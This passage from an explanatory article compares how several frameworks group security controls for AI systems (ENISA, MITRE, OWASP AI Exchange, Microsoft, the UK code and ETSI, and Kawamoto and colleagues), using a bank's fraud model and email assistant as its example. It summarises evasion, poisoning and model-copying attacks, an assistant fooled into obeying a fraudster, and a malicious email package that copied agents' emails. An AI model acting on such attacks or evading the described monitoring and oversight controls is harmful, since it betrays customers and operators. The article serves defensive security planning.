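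The third layer has no counterpart in ENISA's earlier list. For example, a hospital that uses AI in a medical device needs the EU's cybersecurity guidance for such devices as well as general advice on evasion. Under the three-way division, the hospital would have to split the sector's requirements among the organisational, technical and ML-specific groups, and a supervisor would have to gather them again to check them.

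The layers also suggest an order of work, because Polemi and Praça's second layer assumes that the hardware under the AI system is already trustworthy. A 2020 incident in MITRE's catalogue shows why the lower layer matters. An outside researcher found that anyone could register for an account on the private code store of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The store held passwords and keys that gave access to 70,000 video samples. Adversarial training would not have kept an attacker out of the store, and MITRE points out that someone with access to the training data could have made the model misidentify people.

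Polemi and Praça cite a survey of 139 people who work with ML in industry, in which 2.1% (about three people) reported evasion attacks and 1.4% (about two) reported poisoning. Most of the reported attacks concerned the ordinary infrastructure, which supports starting with the first layer. However, the survey misses any attack that nobody noticed.

The first two layers overlap. In the AI layer, Polemi and Praça recommend access control to guard against the disclosure of models, and asset management to guard against the compromise of components. Both are ordinary practices that also belong in the foundations. A bank that worked through the layers separately might buy a second access system for its models when it only needed to extend the first.

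### Dividing by what the control is for

OWASP AI Exchange arranges more than 50 controls under four headings, based mainly on what each control is meant to achieve:

| Heading | What it covers | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Manage | Policies, staff training, suppliers, and conventional protection for data and models | Encrypting the fraud model's weights |
| Have resilient models | Measures during development that help a model withstand hostile inputs | Adversarial training |
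| Watch | Filters and monitoring while the model is in use | Flagging a long series of similar payment attempts |
| Limit | Reducing the sensitive data a model can reveal and the harm it can do | Removing the assistant's refund tool |

"Manage" combines most of ENISA's organisational and technical groups, and the other three headings divide up most of the ML-specific group. A control can appear under two headings; for example, continuous validation (testing a model repeatedly) is under both "Have resilient models" and "Limit".

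The last heading, "Limit", is the most useful addition. It covers measures that still help after an attacker has fooled the model, such as tight permissions, human oversight and the removal of personal data. When the bank designs its email assistant, it can use this heading to work out how much damage the assistant could do if it obeyed a fraudster. ENISA's classification would put these measures in different groups, because permissions are conventional controls and hiding personal data in a training set can be ML-specific.

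The headings also suit organisations that buy their models. According to OWASP AI Exchange, most of the controls are conventional unless an organisation trains its own model. A bank that rents a language model can leave most of "Have resilient models" to the supplier, although it should ask for evidence of the supplier's tests.

The drawback is that "Manage" is a broad category. It includes awareness courses, encrypted disks and supplier contracts, which need a trainer, an engineer and a lawyer respectively.

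### Dividing by stage

The UK government's voluntary code, published in 2025, groups its 13 principles into five phases of an AI system's life: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of the system's life. The standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in the same year. Both are meant to set a baseline for everyone who builds or runs an AI system.

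Classifying controls by stage of the system's life makes it harder to overlook the first and last stages. Suppose the bank replaces its fraud model but leaves the old weights on a disused server. A thief who copies them may find payments that also get past the new model, because it learned from similar data. ENISA's 2021 list has no control for disposing of a model, and Polemi and Praça acknowledge that the agency's earlier work didn't cover the whole life of an AI system. The UK code has a separate principle for disposal. The bank would have to balance disposal against the need to keep some older versions in case it discovers poisoning, for instance by setting a deletion date for each version.

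The code places each principle in only one phase, which is a weakness because most of the work continues for years. It lists staff training on AI threats under the design phase, but the bank hires new clerks long after it has designed the fraud model. An operations team that read only the deployment phase would find advice on communicating with users but miss the principles on security updates and monitoring, which are under maintenance.

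MITRE handles this better by giving each mitigation one or more of six phases in addition to its label. User training has all six, while the hardening of predictive models has only two, data preparation and model engineering. Of MITRE's 37 mitigations, 26 apply during deployment, compared with one of the UK code's 13 principles. MITRE counts a mitigation in every phase in which a team uses it, while the code counts each principle once, so the difference doesn't mean that MITRE considers deployment more important.

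### Dividing by weakness

*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) starts with ML-specific attacks. For each one, it identifies the assets whose weaknesses the attack could exploit, such as a data source, a training program or a finished model, and matches each weakness with a control. For data poisoning, for example, one weakness of a dataset is the lack of a process to detect poisoned records, and the control is to use a detection technique.

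ENISA had also linked threats to vulnerabilities and vulnerabilities to controls, but it then rearranged the controls into its three groups. Kawamoto and colleagues kept the links as the main structure because they wanted to find out which controls were missing. They marked those that researchers had not studied enough. For three attacks on a model in use, the results were:

| Attack | Types of control listed | Not studied enough by January 2023 |
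|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 6 | 0 |
| Copying a model through queries | 6 | 3 |
| Sponge attacks, which waste computing power | 6 | 6 |

This table is more useful than the other schemes for a researcher who wants to know where new work is needed. But "studied enough" is Kawamoto and colleagues' judgement, and it doesn't mean that the problem is solved. For example, the table shows no gaps for evasion, although they say that no known method produces a model that answers correctly on every adversarial example. Researchers may also have filled some of the gaps since 2023.

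The scheme leaves out conventional threats. It covers a fraudster who rebuilds the bank's model from a million of its answers, but not one who breaks into the server and copies the weights, even though the bank loses its model either way. Kawamoto and colleagues describe "pre-attacks", in which an ordinary break-in prepares an ML-specific attack, such as stealing a model in order to plan evasion. For protection against the break-in, they refer readers to the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. A bank that used only their taxonomy would have no plan for preventing this theft, which makes evasion easier, even if it had planned against evasion in detail.

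### Three controls in seven schemes

The table below shows where each scheme puts three controls. "Implied" means that the placement follows from the way the scheme defines the heading.

| Scheme | Access limits on weights | Adversarial training | Staff training on poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's 2021 list | Organisational | Specific to ML | Specific to ML |
| MITRE | Policy | Technical - AI | Policy (implied) |
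| Polemi and Praça | AI layer | AI layer | AI layer (implied) |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Manage | Have resilient models | Manage |
| Microsoft | Technical (implied) | Technical: model training | No entry |
| UK code and ETSI specification | Development | Design (implied) | Design |
| Kawamoto and colleagues | Model poisoning (implied); theft is out of scope | Evasion (implied) | Data poisoning (implied) |

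Adversarial training is the control classified most consistently. It changes a learned model, data scientists carry it out, and it is meant to counter evasion. Schemes that divide controls by kind of work, breadth or purpose therefore all class it as a measure for AI models. The UK code differs only because it groups controls by phase. Its design phase requires systems that can withstand adversarial attacks, and a team would normally choose adversarial training to meet that requirement before training the model.

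Access limits on weights are harder to classify. They are organisational for ENISA and a policy for MITRE, because a manager decides who may copy the weights. Polemi and Praça classify by threat, so they put access control in the AI layer when it prevents the disclosure of a model. OWASP AI Exchange puts it under "Manage", as an existing security measure that now also protects a new asset. Kawamoto and colleagues count access limits as a control if they stop somebody from altering the weights to poison the model, but they treat theft of the same weights as a conventional threat. Microsoft requires role-based access for datasets and has no separate control for weights, although a company could easily extend the rule to them.

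The schemes disagree about staff training because some classify the activity and others classify its content. Running a course is ordinary organisational work, so MITRE and OWASP AI Exchange put it with policies and management. ENISA classified it as ML-specific because the staff learn about ML. A general heading can also lead a scheme to omit relevant content. MITRE's entry on training, for example, recommends teaching developers about malicious AI files and users about deepfakes and phishing, but it doesn't mention the people who label data.

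### Choosing a scheme for a task

The three-way division and MITRE's labels are a good start for assigning owners within one organisation because they roughly match existing departments. The bank would still need to correct individual labels, such as the one that classifies login systems as a policy. The UK code is better for assigning owners between organisations because it states which of its requirements apply to developers, system operators and those who control the data. If the bank rents its language model, the supplier is the developer and the bank is the operator, so the two can divide the requirements before they sign a contract.

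An auditor needs requirements that are precise enough to check. The UK code and the ETSI specification help by using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Microsoft pairs each control with a statement of what could go wrong without it, and provides a scale from "informational" to "critical" for deciding which systems to examine first. The bank's fraud model would probably count as critical because it learns from payment card data, which is subject to strict industry rules.

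Some of Microsoft's entries are too poorly worded to audit. One listed control is that models are continuously retrained as new data arrives, which describes a situation and doesn't protect anything. One piece of testing guidance is that acceptance criteria "haven't been defined and documented", which describes a fault instead of giving advice. An auditor would have to rewrite such entries before using them. The division into organisational, technical and ML-specific controls has no requirements to check, but an auditor can use it to work out what kind of evidence to expect, such as a signed approval, a scan or a success rate.

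Dividing controls by stage is the natural choice for planning the development of a new system. A project manager can turn the five phases of the UK code into a schedule and refuse to start the next phase until the team has met the requirements of the last. With only ENISA's three headings, the manager might discover just before release that the team should have chosen a more resilient model design months earlier. ENISA marked the stages at which each control applies, so a team can re-sort ENISA's list by stage, but the UK code is already organised that way.

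Responding to a known attack requires a list organised by attack. MITRE's catalogue includes a case from September 2025 that resembles the bank's situation. Somebody published a free software package that let AI agents send emails through Postmark, an email delivery service, and gave it a name that made it look official. The first versions were harmless. Once the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a new version that secretly copied every email to the publisher's address.

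If the bank's assistant used this package, staff would need to find the affected systems, remove the package and work out which customers' details had leaked. An AI bill of materials would help them find the systems, and a log of the assistant's actions would help them identify the leaked details. Isolating the assistant's tools from other systems would limit further damage. MITRE labels the bill of materials "Policy" and the other two controls "Technical - Cyber", so someone who searched under a single label would miss at least one control. MITRE avoids this problem by linking mitigations to attack techniques. It also records whether each technique is merely feasible, has worked in a demonstration or has occurred in a real attack, which helps a team decide what to deal with first.

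Kawamoto and colleagues' taxonomy would be less useful here, since the model behaved correctly and the fault was in ordinary software. It would be more useful if the bank found poisoned records in its training data. The team could then check the controls for the data source, the dataset, the training program and the model.

### Linking the schemes

An organisation can use more than one scheme. The bank could keep a single list of controls in a spreadsheet, with columns for the kind of work, the stage, the attack and the owner, and sort it by whichever column the task requires. MITRE's data file works partly like this, because each mitigation has both a label and a set of phases.

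Several projects are trying to connect the published lists. OpenCRE, a sister project of OWASP AI Exchange, collects requirements shared by different security standards and links each one to the relevant passages. OWASP AI Exchange also plans to map its own content to the frameworks of NIST, MITRE and ETSI. OWASP AI Exchange's grouping of controls could influence future standards, since the project has contributed 70 pages to each of the drafts of ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282. MITRE links four of its AI mitigations (encryption, code signing, user training and restrictions on loading software libraries) to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. None of the four has the label "Technical - AI".

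These links show which entries correspond, but not which arrangement works best. Kawamoto and colleagues compared their taxonomy with earlier ones from ENISA, NIST and MITRE and concluded that it covered more kinds of damage and threat than ENISA's and NIST's. But they were assessing their own work, and they compared what the schemes contain, not how well people use them. No published experiment seems to have had teams protect the same system with different schemes. A large company could run a small one by giving two teams the same design, one with ENISA's list and the other with the UK code, and comparing which controls each team overlooked.
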